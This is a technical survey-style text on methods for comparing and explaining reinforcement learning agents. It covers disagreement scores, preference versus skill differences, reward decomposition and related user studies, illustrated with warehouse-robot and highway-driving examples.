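| Robot A | Robot A | 8 − 7 = 1 | 8 − (−2) = 10 | 11 |

Only the top two rows give the correct total. In the top row, entering the short aisle looks terrible because the fourth robot would drive from then on. Robot A makes up for it by slowing down. In the middle row, the junction is the only disagreement, and robot A's choice is slightly better. So even an exact score can depend on which agent leads, and one clip from the top row could badly mislead a viewer.

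DISAGREEMENTS already collects part of what the lemma requires. The Leader's runs supply the visits, and each branch shows what happens when the Disagreer takes its own action and carries on. It lacks a branch in which the Leader's action comes first and the Disagreer then takes over. If the program ran both branches to the end of the episode, the difference between their total rewards would estimate the term in brackets without using either agent's Q-values. In a task with chance events, it would have to average many runs of each branch.

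Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, proposed a score that also uses accumulated reward and how often a policy visits each state. It compares an agent with a baseline policy. A state is important if switching to the baseline there, and staying with it, would greatly change the reward that follows. Lee demonstrated the method on standard test tasks, including a grid world and blackjack.

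Because the switch is permanent, the comparison at one state includes the effects of every later disagreement. If a robot and its baseline differ only at a crossing near the end of the route, switching at the start of the route still changes the reward, even though the two behave identically there. The lemma avoids this by changing one action at a time. Lee's comparison instead measures what would happen if someone replaced the agent at a given point.

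### Why the largest disagreement need not show the better agent

Ranking disagreements by size alone can put the state where the weaker agent does best at the top of the summary. Suppose two agents disagree in two states. Agent 1 chooses the actions during the runs, the gaps in value between the two agents' choices are calculated from agent 2's true Q-values, and discounting is small enough to ignore.

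| Disagreement | Better action | Gap in reward | Visits per episode | Contribution per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare state | Agent 1's | 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 for agent 1 |
| Common state | Agent 2's | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 for agent 2 |

Agent 2 is better by 0.44 points per episode. But a summary that ranks disagreements by the size of the gap starts with the rare state, where agent 1 makes a much better choice. A viewer who sees only that clip will probably pick agent 1. Agent 1 would be the better agent only if the rare state came up more than once in every twelve episodes.

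Sampling gives frequent states some advantage. With ten simulated episodes, as in Amitai and Amir's experiments, a state that comes up in one episode out of 100 has about a 10% chance of appearing. Once it appears, however, its score doesn't depend on how often it occurs, and a viewer can't tell from the clip whether the situation is common or rare. A separate problem is that states no run reaches are never ranked.

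Dandekar and colleagues derived a limit on the harm from several disagreements that makes this weighting explicit. They studied agents that learn from people's preferences between pairs of short clips. In their work, a disagreement is a gap between a person's belief about how well the agent will act and the belief that would lead to the best training result. If the gap is large enough, training produces a policy that takes a different action in that state. They proved that if such gaps, of sizes $\delta_1$ to $\delta_k$, change the action in $k$ states, then

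$$J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_2) - \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{k} d^{\pi_1}(s_i)\, \delta_i$$

where $\pi_2$ is the policy that results from the ideal beliefs and $\pi_1$ the policy that results from the mistaken ones. The proof assumes that people's preferences contain no noise and that the policy stores a separate action for each state.

The final step of the proof also applies to any two deterministic agents if $\delta_i$ is defined as the most value that $\pi_1$'s action could lose in state $s_i$, measured by $\pi_2$'s true Q-values. A developer could use the result to check an update, with the old agent as $\pi_2$ and the new one as $\pi_1$. The result bounds how much worse the new agent can be, but it doesn't count gains in states where the new agent is better.

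Dandekar and colleagues also give a cruder limit, which replaces the sum with the largest $\delta$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and there are three disagreements. One could lead to a loss of 6 points and takes up 0.01% of the new agent's time. The other two could each lead to a loss of 0.5 points and each take up 1% of its time. The cruder limit on the total loss is 6 / 0.01 = 600 points, while the weighted limit is (0.0006 + 0.005 + 0.005) / 0.01 = 1.06 points, almost all of it from the two smaller disagreements.

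Multiplying each score by a visit count would be a simple improvement for someone who wants the agent with the higher average. The program would first have to group similar states, because the same arrangement of cars may never occur twice on a busy simulated road. Someone looking for a flaw may still prefer the unweighted ranking. A robot that drives into a forklift once in 1,000 deliveries is worth knowing about even if it hardly affects the average, particularly if the reward function penalizes the collision too lightly. A summary could serve both purposes by showing the largest disagreements and how often each one occurs.

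### When the values or the horizon mislead

A single extreme Q-value can distort the score. Suppose the Q-values of two robots range from 0 to 10. The Leader's Q-values for the two end states are 8 and 3, and the Disagreer's are 5 and 6. After rescaling, the sums are 1.3 and 0.9, and the score is 0.4. Now suppose the Leader also has a Q-value of −90 for driving off a loading dock. Its range grows from 10 to 100, so its rescaled values for the end states become 0.98 and 0.93. The sums are now 1.48 and 1.53. The score drops to 0.05 and the second end state now has the higher sum, although both robots' Q-values for these states before rescaling are the same as they were.

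If both agents had the same extreme value, all the scores would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would not change. Unequal ranges, however, can change the ranking. A developer could set each agent's range by the 1st and 99th percentiles of its Q-values instead of the minimum and maximum. This would prevent a single faulty estimate from setting the scale, but genuine disasters are also rare and extreme, and some would fall outside the range. Capping their rescaled values at 0 or 1 would make a disaster count no more than an ordinary bad outcome, so it would be safer to allow values below 0 and above 1.

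Adding two valuations helps when the agents make different mistakes, but may not help when they share one. For example, robot C cannot detect forklifts, but robot A's Q-values still reflect the danger. If neither robot could detect them, and one drove on at the crossing while the other turned back for an unrelated reason, both might value the two end states almost equally. The score would then be close to zero for a disagreement that could end in a crash. Shared errors are likely when agents learn in the same simulator, because neither experiences anything the simulator leaves out.

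The last-state score also depends on the Leader's estimate of the state where the Disagreer ends up, and the Leader may have little experience of such states. Lee tested deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate Q-values, on states that had been changed in meaningful ways, and found that they failed to generalize. This is a reason to trust the score least when the two agents behave very differently, which is also when a person would most want to compare them.

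**The choice of $h$.** If the agents' Q-values were accurate and the score included the rewards along the way, one step would be enough, because the value of the next state would account for everything that followed. A longer horizon $h$ replaces some of the agents' estimates with simulated outcomes.

A short horizon can miss delayed harm when the agents don't foresee it. Suppose one robot stops to charge its battery, while another drives on and runs out of power ten minutes later, or 120 steps of five seconds each, blocking an aisle. After 5 or 10 steps, the horizons in Amitai and Amir's experiments, the robot that skipped charging would be ahead. If neither robot's Q-values take the battery into account, the score won't reflect the blockage.

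Setting $h$ to 120 would include the halt, but in ten minutes each robot also makes many other decisions and meets different traffic. One may end up in a worse position because of a choice it made in the ninth minute, and the score would attribute the difference to the charging decision at the start. Repeating the simulation would average out the differences in traffic but not the effect of the agents' later choices. The program could remove that effect by having the same agent control both branches after the first action, as in the performance difference lemma.

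## Telling differences in skill from differences in preference

A disagreement score ranks disagreements by size but does not show whether one agent is worse at the task or both are good at it and pursue different outcomes. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues call a difference ability-based if one agent learned the task better and generally outperforms the other, and preference-based if both agents do the task competently but follow different strategies.

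In one example, a car has to move from the center lane into the right lane, where another car is driving. One agent speeds up and merges ahead of the other car, while the second slows down and merges behind it. Both merge safely, so a buyer has to decide whether arriving sooner matters more than keeping a wide margin. If the second agent slowed down only because it had never learned to accelerate properly, the buyer would have no trade-off to consider, and the developer should train that agent further.

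Gajcin and colleagues wrote that earlier comparison methods, including DISAGREEMENTS, disregard preferences. That is a fair criticism of the last-state score, in which opposite preferences cancel out. But Amitai and Amir trained their Highway agents on different reward functions: one for speed and a clear lane ahead, one for distance from the nearest cars, and one for speed and staying in the rightmost lane. They had no way to label disagreements by type, and they listed this as future work.

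### Three conditions for a preference

Gajcin and colleagues collect disagreements in the same way as DISAGREEMENTS, following each agent for $k$ steps after they part. They then keep a disagreement only if it meets three conditions. The confidence condition requires the agents to be sure of their choices in the disagreement state $s_d$:

$$\frac{\max_a \mathrm{softmax}(Q_A(s_d)) + \max_a \mathrm{softmax}(Q_B(s_d))}{2} > \alpha$$

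The softmax function turns an agent's Q-values for a state into positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing each $e^{Q(s,a)}$ by the sum of these exponentials over all actions. The largest of the resulting numbers is close to 1 if one action's Q-value is much higher than the rest.

The state condition requires the agents to value the disagreement state about equally, and the outcome condition requires each agent to value the state it reaches, $o_A$ or $o_B$, about as highly as the other values its own:

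$$|V_A(s_d) - V_B(s_d)| < \beta \qquad\qquad |V_A(o_A) - V_B(o_B)| < \gamma$$

The values $V$ are each agent's highest Q-values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the agents start with equal values but one ends up rating its position far lower, Gajcin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that agent's inferior ability. Each agent rates only its own outcome, unlike in the last-state score, so two agents with opposite preferences can both end with high values.

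The experiments used $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = \gamma = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, with 1,000 episodes for each comparison. Gajcin and colleagues suggest thresholds between 0.8 and 1 for $\alpha$ and at or below 0.1 for $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

### From disagreements to a sentence

The disagreements that remain are still too many to read through, so the program summarizes them one state feature at a time. For a feature such as speed, it takes the difference $d$ between the two agents' outcomes in each disagreement and runs a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is too large to be chance:

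$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of disagreements. If the p-value is below 0.05, the feature goes into a sentence template. For a cautious agent and a faster one, the resulting sentence describes the cautious agent as preferring smaller x, y, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle.

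The speed is easy to understand, and the smaller y means the cautious car has made less progress along the road. The sentence leaves out that one car merges behind and the other ahead, which is what a buyer would want to know. That depends on the position of the agent's car relative to the other car, but the program tests each coordinate separately. Adding the distance between the cars as a feature would make the sentence clearer. The sentence also gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether the cautious car is slower by 1% or by 30%.

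### The merging experiment

In the simulator, both cars start at a speed of 15, with a maximum of 20. At each step, the agent can change its speed by 10%, turn the steering wheel by 3 degrees either way, or do nothing. An episode ends when the agent merges, which earns 1,000 points, or crashes, which loses 1,000. The reward function also includes five weighted terms, for the distance to the right lane, closeness to the other car, changes in speed, changes in heading, and progress along the road. The weight on progress, $p$, is 0 for the "safe" agent. Gajcin and colleagues raised $p$ and kept the other weights the same.

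For each $p$, they trained two agents for 100,000 steps and a third for only 10,000, which was too few to learn any meaningful strategy. They compared one of the fully trained agents with the safe agent, with its equally trained twin, and with the undertrained agent:

| Weight on progress ($p$) | Disagreements with the safe agent | Of these, preference-based | Disagreements with the twin | Disagreements with the undertrained agent |
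|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 2,910 | 2,691 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | 2,000 | 2,001 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | 1,843 | 2,006 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

None of the disagreements with the twins or the undertrained agents met all three conditions. The twins shared a reward function and had equal training but still produced thousands of disagreements, so a raw count reveals little about preferences.

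To check the first comparison, Gajcin and colleagues measured each agent's average speed and its average distance along the road from the other car when merging. Only the agent with $p = 1$ merged behind the other car and averaged less than the starting speed, as a safe driver would. The agents with higher weights drove faster and merged ahead. The conditions had therefore detected a preference in exactly the three agents that drove differently from the safe one.

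This supports the overall result for four agents, but it does not show that the program labeled any individual disagreement correctly. The count also may not measure how strong a preference is. About 7% of the disagreements passed for $p = 2$ and 34% for $p = 4$, although both agents merged ahead. The higher share could reflect a stronger preference for speed, or Q-values that happened to clear the thresholds more often.

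The zeros for the undertrained agents are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent that has learned almost nothing is easy to exclude. If it rated all five actions equally, its confidence would be 0.2. Even if the other agent were fully confident, their average confidence would be only 0.6, so the confidence condition would reject every disagreement regardless of the agents' outcomes. A harder test would use an agent that is competent in most situations but has one serious defect.

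### How the confidence condition can fail

The formula averages the two agents' confidence, so one agent's high confidence can offset the other's low confidence. Confidences of 1.0 and 0.61, for example, average 0.805, which passes the threshold. But the second agent may give its next-best action 0.39, which means its preference is not strong. Requiring the lower of the two confidences to exceed the threshold would prevent this.

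The condition also depends on the scale of the rewards. Gajcin and colleagues rescale Q-values before comparing state values, but they can't have used the rescaled values for confidence. With five actions and Q-values between 0 and 1, the softmax is highest when one action has a value of 1 and the others 0, which gives

$$\frac{e}{e + 4} \approx 0.40$$

The program must use the original Q-values, because otherwise no disagreement could reach 0.8. A developer can therefore change an agent's confidence by scaling its rewards, without changing its behavior. At the warehouse junction, robot A values the short aisle at 8 and the long aisle at 7, which gives a confidence of 0.73. Doubling all of its rewards would raise its confidence to 0.88, and it would still choose the short aisle.

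In the merging task, an action rated about 2.8 points above four equally rated alternatives reaches a confidence of 0.8. Merging is worth 1,000 points, so a very small preference may pass the threshold. Dividing the lead by the agent's full range of Q-values would remove the dependence on scale, but a single extreme value could then distort the result.

### How a defect can pass as a preference

The other two conditions use the agents' own estimates, and an agent with a defect may assign a high value to a bad outcome. In the warehouse example, robot A takes the short aisle at the junction and robot B takes the long one. At the crossing, robot A brakes, while robot C, which can't detect forklifts, drives on. Suppose the Q-values of robots A and C range from −12 to 9.5, and those of robot B from −13 to 9.5.

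| Comparison | Average confidence | Difference in state value | Difference in outcome value | Preference-based? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B at the junction, 10 seconds later | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Yes |
| A and B at the junction, 20 seconds later | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.42 | No |
| A and C at the crossing, 10 seconds later | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |

The top row is correct because the developers of robots A and B rewarded different things. Ten seconds later, the same disagreement fails the outcome condition. Like the last-state score, the condition does not count the 10 points that robot A has already earned, so the program would classify robot A as less able because it finished first. Something similar could happen in the merging task, where the episode ends as soon as a car has merged.

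The bottom row shows a more serious mistake. Robots A and C have the same reward function, so they can't disagree because their developers rewarded different things. Robot C has an even chance of hitting the forklift, yet it rates its position beyond the crossing highly even after a collision, because the 20 points it lost are in the past. A buyer who trusted the label would believe that robot C prefers to drive fast.

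Adding the rewards from the $k$ steps to the outcome value would help with both errors. If an agent's estimates are accurate and nothing happens by chance, this sum equals the agent's value for the disagreement state, so the outcome condition would test whether each agent's result matched its estimate. The junction would pass after 20 seconds as well as after 10. The crossing would fail whenever robot C hit the forklift, with a difference of about 0.9. It would still pass on runs where the robot happened to miss the forklift, so the program would need to repeat each branch.

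A developer who has both reward functions can run each agent and score it under both, without relying on the agents' estimates. If each agent scores higher than the other under its own function, they differ in preference. If one agent scores higher under both, it is more skilled, at least as measured by those two functions. Robots A and B each score higher under their own reward functions, while robot C scores lower than robot A under the function they share.

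### Repeated disagreements in the t-test

The t-test assumes the disagreements are independent, but several can come from one episode, and their ten-step branches may overlap. Different episodes may also be nearly identical. Three of the disagreement totals in the results table are exactly 2,000 or 3,000 over 1,000 episodes, and two more are 2,001 and 2,006. This suggests that some pairs of agents had the same two or three disagreements in almost every episode, as deterministic agents would if the episodes began similarly.

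Counting the same disagreement repeatedly can make a weak result look significant. Suppose the agents' speeds differ by an average of 0.5 over ten distinct disagreements, with a standard deviation of 2. Then $t$ is 0.5 / (2 / √10) ≈ 0.8, far from significant. If each disagreement appears 100 times, $n$ rises to 1,000 and $t$ to about 7.9, although the repeats add no new information. Averaging the differences within each episode before the test would correct for overlapping branches. If whole episodes repeat each other, the developer would have to vary the starting positions and the other car's speed.

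Gajcin and colleagues name two limits of their method, which depends on the choice of thresholds and compares only two policies. They hoped to learn the thresholds automatically and to extend the method to more policies. A later survey, *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that contrastive methods mostly compare the states that decisions lead to and suggests that these methods could also refer to goals and objectives. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) still describes two policies by the states where they behave differently, but it makes the explanation part of optimizing a policy.

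### Policies trained for several objectives

Preferences are easier to compare when the developer keeps the objectives separate. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each objective its own reward function and produces a set of policies with different trade-offs. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto set, and their scores form the Pareto front. If the warehouse objectives are short journeys and few encounters with people, robots A and B both belong to the Pareto set. A robot that took 40 seconds by an empty route would not, because robot B is faster and encounters just as few people.

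Dominance therefore suggests a difference in skill, while a trade-off suggests a difference in preference. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) use a similar idea to explain a single agent. They group short stretches of its behavior into clusters, train new policies that each leave out one cluster, and measure how each objective changes. If every objective gets worse, they suspect poor training data. If one improves while another declines, they conclude that the missing behavior helped the agent trade one objective for the other.

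A difference that looks like a trade-off can still come from a defect. Robot C gets past the crossing ten seconds sooner than robot A but has more collisions, so neither dominates the other. We can tell that robot C's loss of safety was unintended only by checking the weights the developer chose.

An explanation can also put amounts on a trade-off. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a robot that crosses a building while balancing travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. For each objective, a program searches for another Pareto-optimal route that improves on the robot's route by a set amount, then reports how much worse the other objectives would become. In one example, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. These amounts are more useful to a buyer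 than a list of smaller and larger coordinates. In an experiment, such explanations significantly improved people's judgments of whether the robot's choice suited a given preference. But the program calculates its routes from a complete model of the building, and developers of learned agents often have no such model.

Scores on the objectives can also leave out behavior that matters to the user. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, sampled 1,000 combinations of weights for a highway agent with three objectives: speed, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. This left 12 policies that no other policy dominated, all of which avoided collisions well. They grouped the policies once by scores and once by behavior, and the two groupings mostly matched no better than chance. Among three fast policies with similar scores, two overtook readily, while the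 third stayed far behind the car in front.

Osika and colleagues then search for groupings of policies that work reasonably well for both scores and behavior, so that a person can look at one typical policy from each group. On a measure of how well the groupings cover both aims, their method clearly beat a standard method in one of four tasks (2.45 against 1.75), was slightly ahead in two, and was slightly behind in the other. They left user studies for future work.

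They represent each policy's behavior by its five most important states according to HIGHLIGHTS, so, again, the separate summaries may cover different situations. The states don't include the actions taken. They also compute the distance between policies by comparing the states position by position, so two policies with the same five states in a different order would appear to differ.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, criticizes the earlier method for its sensitivity to design choices and its need for Q-values. Mone and colleagues instead train a neural network to turn sequences of states and actions into points, so that similar behavior ends up close together, and average the points from 50 runs of each policy. They then look for neighboring policies on the Pareto front with a high ratio of behavioral distance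 to distance in scores:

$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{d_{\text{behavior}}(i,j)}{d_{\text{scores}}(i,j)}$$

For a simulated hopping robot with 160 policies, neighbors on the front usually behaved alike, but a few pairs did not. In videos of one such pair, the researchers could see one policy lunge forward with large, abrupt movements while its neighbor stayed more upright and moved smoothly. For a simulated running robot, the pair they selected looked much the same, so a high ratio does not guarantee a difference people would notice.

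Mone and colleagues also built a small game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Some policies go left and others go right for nearly the same scores, but the direction would matter a great deal to an owner if the waters on the left were closed to the vessel. Gajcin and colleagues' conditions would probably exclude this disagreement, because accurate Q-values for the two directions would be almost equal and neither agent would be confident. Mone and colleagues' workflow flags the pair of policies so that someone who knows about the closed waters can decide whether the difference matters.

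## Contrasting the outcomes of two choices

Someone who knows that one submarine turns left and another turns right has no reason to prefer either without knowing where each direction leads. The same is true of most disagreements, so a comparison also has to show what happens after each choice. Explanations based on outcomes are fairly common for single agents. Saulières counted 16 works that explain a choice by the states expected to follow it and 10 that explain it by the reward.

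A program can simulate a choice and record what happens, or it can predict the outcome from the agent's estimates, which may be wrong. If the developer kept the parts of the reward separate during training, the program can also split the prediction into those parts, such as the reward predicted for speed and for choice of lane.

### From a "why not?" question to a second policy

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, proposed a way to turn that alternative into a policy. In their example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right, past traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right to the wall and then up.

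The method adds a bonus, $Q_I$, to the agent's learned Q-values, $Q_t$, for the actions the user suggested:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The second policy chooses its actions by $Q_f$. If someone asks robot A why it doesn't take the long aisle, the bonus for the long aisle must exceed 8 − 7 = 1 point for this policy to choose it. The bonus shrinks in proportion to $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the state where the question arose and $\sigma$ is set by the developer. At a distance of $3\sigma$ this factor is about 0.0001, so the agent is following its learned policy again.

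The published formula for the bonus looks faulty. It starts from the immediate reward of the suggested action minus that of the learned action. When the suggested action has the lower immediate reward, this difference is negative, and the bonus would push the agent away from the suggestion. Reversing the sign would help, but immediate rewards would still leave out later penalties. The gap between the two actions' Q-values would be a safer basis.

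A program then simulates both policies with a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. This produces two lists of coordinates. These would mean little to most users, so a set of classifiers translates them into concepts such as "next to the forest" and outcomes such as "in a trap". The explanation leaves out consequences that appear on both lists. If both routes pass the forest but only the suggested one ends in a trap, the explanation mentions only the trap.

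This comparison ignores amounts. A route with one step beside the forest and a route with five could produce the same entry, which would then drop out of the comparison. The t-test on outcome features in the merging experiment would detect the difference. Van der Waa and colleagues also suggest following only the most likely path, though they mention a model of all the possible paths as an alternative. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, object that one path can leave out much of what might happen. If each of ten steps carries a 5% chance of a crash, the most likely path has no crash, yet about 40% of runs end in one. They also object that the method needs a fully known model of the environment. This is too strong, because van der Waa and colleagues allow for a learned model, although a learned model would add its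 own errors.

In a pilot survey, 82 participants saw pairs of example explanations for the grid and picked the one that better helped them understand the agent. The explanations covered either only the next action or the whole policy, and gave either all the consequences or only the contrast with a second-best option. When asked what had guided their choices, participants said they favored explanations that addressed strategy and gave ample information.

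The survey measured which explanations people liked, not whether they could predict the agent's next move or spot a mistake. Van der Waa and colleagues note that an explanation of a single action may have seemed trivial because the best next action in the grid was usually obvious. Participants' preference for ample information also fits poorly with a method that uses contrasts to keep explanations short.

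### Playing out an agent's second choice

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that doesn't require a question from the user. COViz adapts DISAGREEMENTS to a single agent and uses the agent's second choice as the alternative. At every state of a run, the program forces the action with the second-highest Q-value, returns control to the agent, and saves the states of the first $k = 7$ steps. As in DISAGREEMENTS, the run then resumes from the same state, and the viewer sees both paths in one clip.

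Branching at every state adds 560 steps of simulation to an 80-step run. To choose clips for a summary, Amitai and colleagues ran each agent 200 times and kept four states with high last-state scores, which they calculated from that agent's values.

A Q-value estimates the return from taking an action and then following the agent's policy. The forced branch in a COViz clip shows this happening, so a viewer can check, for seven steps, whether the agent was right to rate one action above the other. DISAGREEMENTS has no branch in which one robot makes the choice and the other carries on, but forcing robot B's choice on robot A would add one.

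A single forced action often changes little. When Amitai and colleagues selected states by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, the agent went straight back to its original path, so the two paths were almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future work.

### Splitting the expected reward into components

A path shows what happened but leaves the viewer to guess which part of it the agent was after. Reward decomposition addresses this by training a separate Q-value for each component $c$ of the reward. The agent acts on their sum:

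$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain a choice between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ by the difference in each component, drawn as a bar chart:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive bar is a reason to choose $a_1$, and a negative bar is a reason against it. In a simulated moon landing, the bars showed that agents which landed safely based almost all of their decisions on shaping rewards, which are extra points for things like slowing down and approaching the pad. The rewards for landing or crashing hardly influenced them. A developer who watched only the landings would have had no reason to suspect this.

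Each bar is a total over the future, so it depends on both the size of a reward and how often it arrives. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a Pac-Man agent that earned 1 point for a normal pill and 5 for a power pill. The agent concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them.

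### One disagreement shown in three ways

In an invented example, two cars with the same three reward components drive in the middle lane behind a slow truck. The developer of the "fast" car gave more weight to speed, and the developer of the "right-lane" car gave more weight to keeping right.

An action label describes the disagreement only as the fast car moving left and the right-lane car moving right. It leaves out every consequence, including whether the two cars end up in the same place.

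When the disagreement is shown as two paths, the viewer watches seven steps. The fast car passes the truck and squeezes in front of another car, while the right-lane car settles behind a van. The viewer can judge the speeds and the gaps between vehicles. The clip doesn't show why a car drove as it did, because a car whose developer rewarded lane changes might have driven the same way. It also doesn't show what happens after the seventh step.

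**As reward bars**, the disagreement consists of the following Q-values:

| Car and action | Speed | Right lane | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast car, move left | 9 | 1 | −1 | 9 |
| Fast car, move right | 5 | 3 | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| Right-lane car, move left | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Right-lane car, move right | 2 | 8 | −0.5 | 9.5 |

For the fast car, moving left gains 4 points from speed, loses 2 from the right lane and loses 0.5 from collisions. For the right-lane car, the same move gains 1, loses 6 and loses 0.5. Both cars predict more speed and more risk on the left, but the speed has a different value for each. The bars don't show where the other vehicles are or whether the predictions are correct. As with other Q-values, a viewer can't compare bar lengths between cars.

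Shortening the bar chart can remove the information a buyer most needs. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages, and then the fewest disadvantages needed to show why those advantages matter. For the fast car, the gain of 4 from speed outweighs the total loss of 2.5, so speed is the only advantage kept. The only disadvantage kept is the larger loss, from the right lane, so the explanation omits the added risk of a collision.

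The bars also hide when the rewards arrive. Ruggeri and colleagues train a predictor to estimate the expected outcome $O_h(s,a)$ separately for each future step $h$, which splits a Q-value by time:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, O_h(s,a)$$

The outcome can be a reward or an event. For example, a chart could show the probability of a crash at each of the next 20 steps for each action. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the steps from $H$ onward can contribute at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$, which is a share $\gamma^H$ of the largest possible total. For a seven-step window, that share is 48% when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 93% when $\gamma$ is 0.99. A short clip can therefore leave out most of the discounted reward that the agent was trained to maximize.

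### What people inferred about an agent's preferences

Four user studies tested whether such explanations help people work out an agent's priorities. Septon and colleagues ran two, with 127 participants for a highway simulator and 159 for Pac-Man after exclusions. Participants saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random from the agent's runs, either as short videos or as still images with reward bars. For each pair of components, they judged which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent.

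People who saw reward bars were significantly more accurate in both simulators. HIGHLIGHTS videos improved accuracy over randomly chosen videos only in Pac-Man. One highway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, a fairly small difference. Participants' success rate for this agent was 18% with random videos, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS videos, 44% with bars on random states and 55% with bars on HIGHLIGHTS states.

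Amitai and colleagues then compared reward bars with COViz on three highway agents. In the first study, they recruited 147 people, analyzed the answers of 115, and gave each person one type of explanation. In the second, they analyzed 49 of 50 people, who each saw all three types of local explanation, one per agent. The percentages are the average share of correct answers:

| Explanation | People in study 1 | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 |
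|---|---|---|---|
| Summary videos only | 27 | 31% | Not tested |
| Two paths (COViz) | 30 | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 31 | 45% | 48% |
| Two paths and reward bars | 27 | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either explanation alone, and paths and bars did not differ significantly. The combination was always shown last in the second study, so practice could have raised its score, but the first study did not have this problem and produced almost the same score.

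It is less clear how much the paths help without the bars. Amitai and colleagues describe both single explanations as better than guessing. That would be right if participants could also answer "indifferent", as in the studies by Septon and colleagues, because guessing among three answers succeeds 33% of the time. But the sample question from Amitai and colleagues offers only two components, and guessing between two would succeed 50% of the time, more often than participants did with either explanation alone. The paper is also inconsistent about which agent benefited most. The text says Agent 1 prefers lane changes to the right lane, while the table of rewards gives those preferences to Agent 3.

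Participants in the second study were most accurate with the combination, but 26 of the 49 ranked it last and 28 ranked COViz first. One participant found the combination too confusing.

The task also suited reward bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge about their own studies. Asking which component an agent values more is close to asking which bar is taller. These results do not show that bars would help someone notice a dangerous maneuver.

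### When the prediction and the simulation part

A flawed agent may predict a good result and reach a bad one. Robot C, which can't detect forklifts, would have a bar of zero for collisions at the crossing, so a buyer who saw only the bars would think driving on was safe. A single simulated path would miss the collision half the time, so a developer should compare each bar with the average reward for that component over many branches.

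An agent can also be too pessimistic about the action it rejects. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past hands. Compared with a well-trained agent, it overestimated how often taking another card would put it over 21, so it stopped too early. Simulating only its chosen action would never expose this mistake, because the simulation would never show what happens when the agent takes another card. Simulating the rejected action as well, as COViz does, would expose it.

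Yau and colleagues record a map of the states an agent expects to visit, updating it alongside the Q-values during training. They prove that the Q-values alone are generally not enough to reconstruct this map afterwards. In their example, an agent can go up or down, and either route can end in a reward of 2. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, whichever route the agent expects to take. They also prove that the map agrees with the Q-values if the agent stores its values in a table and both start at zero, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

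Ruggeri and colleagues' predictor can work with a finished agent, but it learns what the agent's policy actually leads to, so it is closer to a simulator than to a record of the agent's expectations. If it is accurate, it will forecast robot C's collisions, which robot C does not expect.

An agent that perceives everything correctly can still make false predictions because of how it learns its reward components. Septon and colleagues and Amitai and colleagues both describe an architecture in which each component learns as if the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that component alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained such an agent on a grid with gold and treasure. Directly below the treasure, the agent moved into a wall and stayed in place until the episode ended. Its gold component predicted the reward for fetching the gold next, and its treasure component predicted the reward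 for fetching the treasure. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode without the gold, whereas the total predicted for staying put included both rewards.

Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by updating every component for the best overall action, and they prove that the components then converge to their correct values when the agent uses a table. Septon and colleagues checked that splitting the reward did not harm their highway agent's performance. But a good total score doesn't show that the individual bars are accurate. Some participants may therefore have learned the preferences correctly from bars that showed the wrong future rewards.

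An agent's predictions can differ from a simulation and still be right given what the agent can observe. Yau and colleagues found such a gap in CartPole, where the simulator repeats the same run exactly but the agent sees only a coarse version of the starting position. The agent's predictions therefore correctly covered many possible futures.

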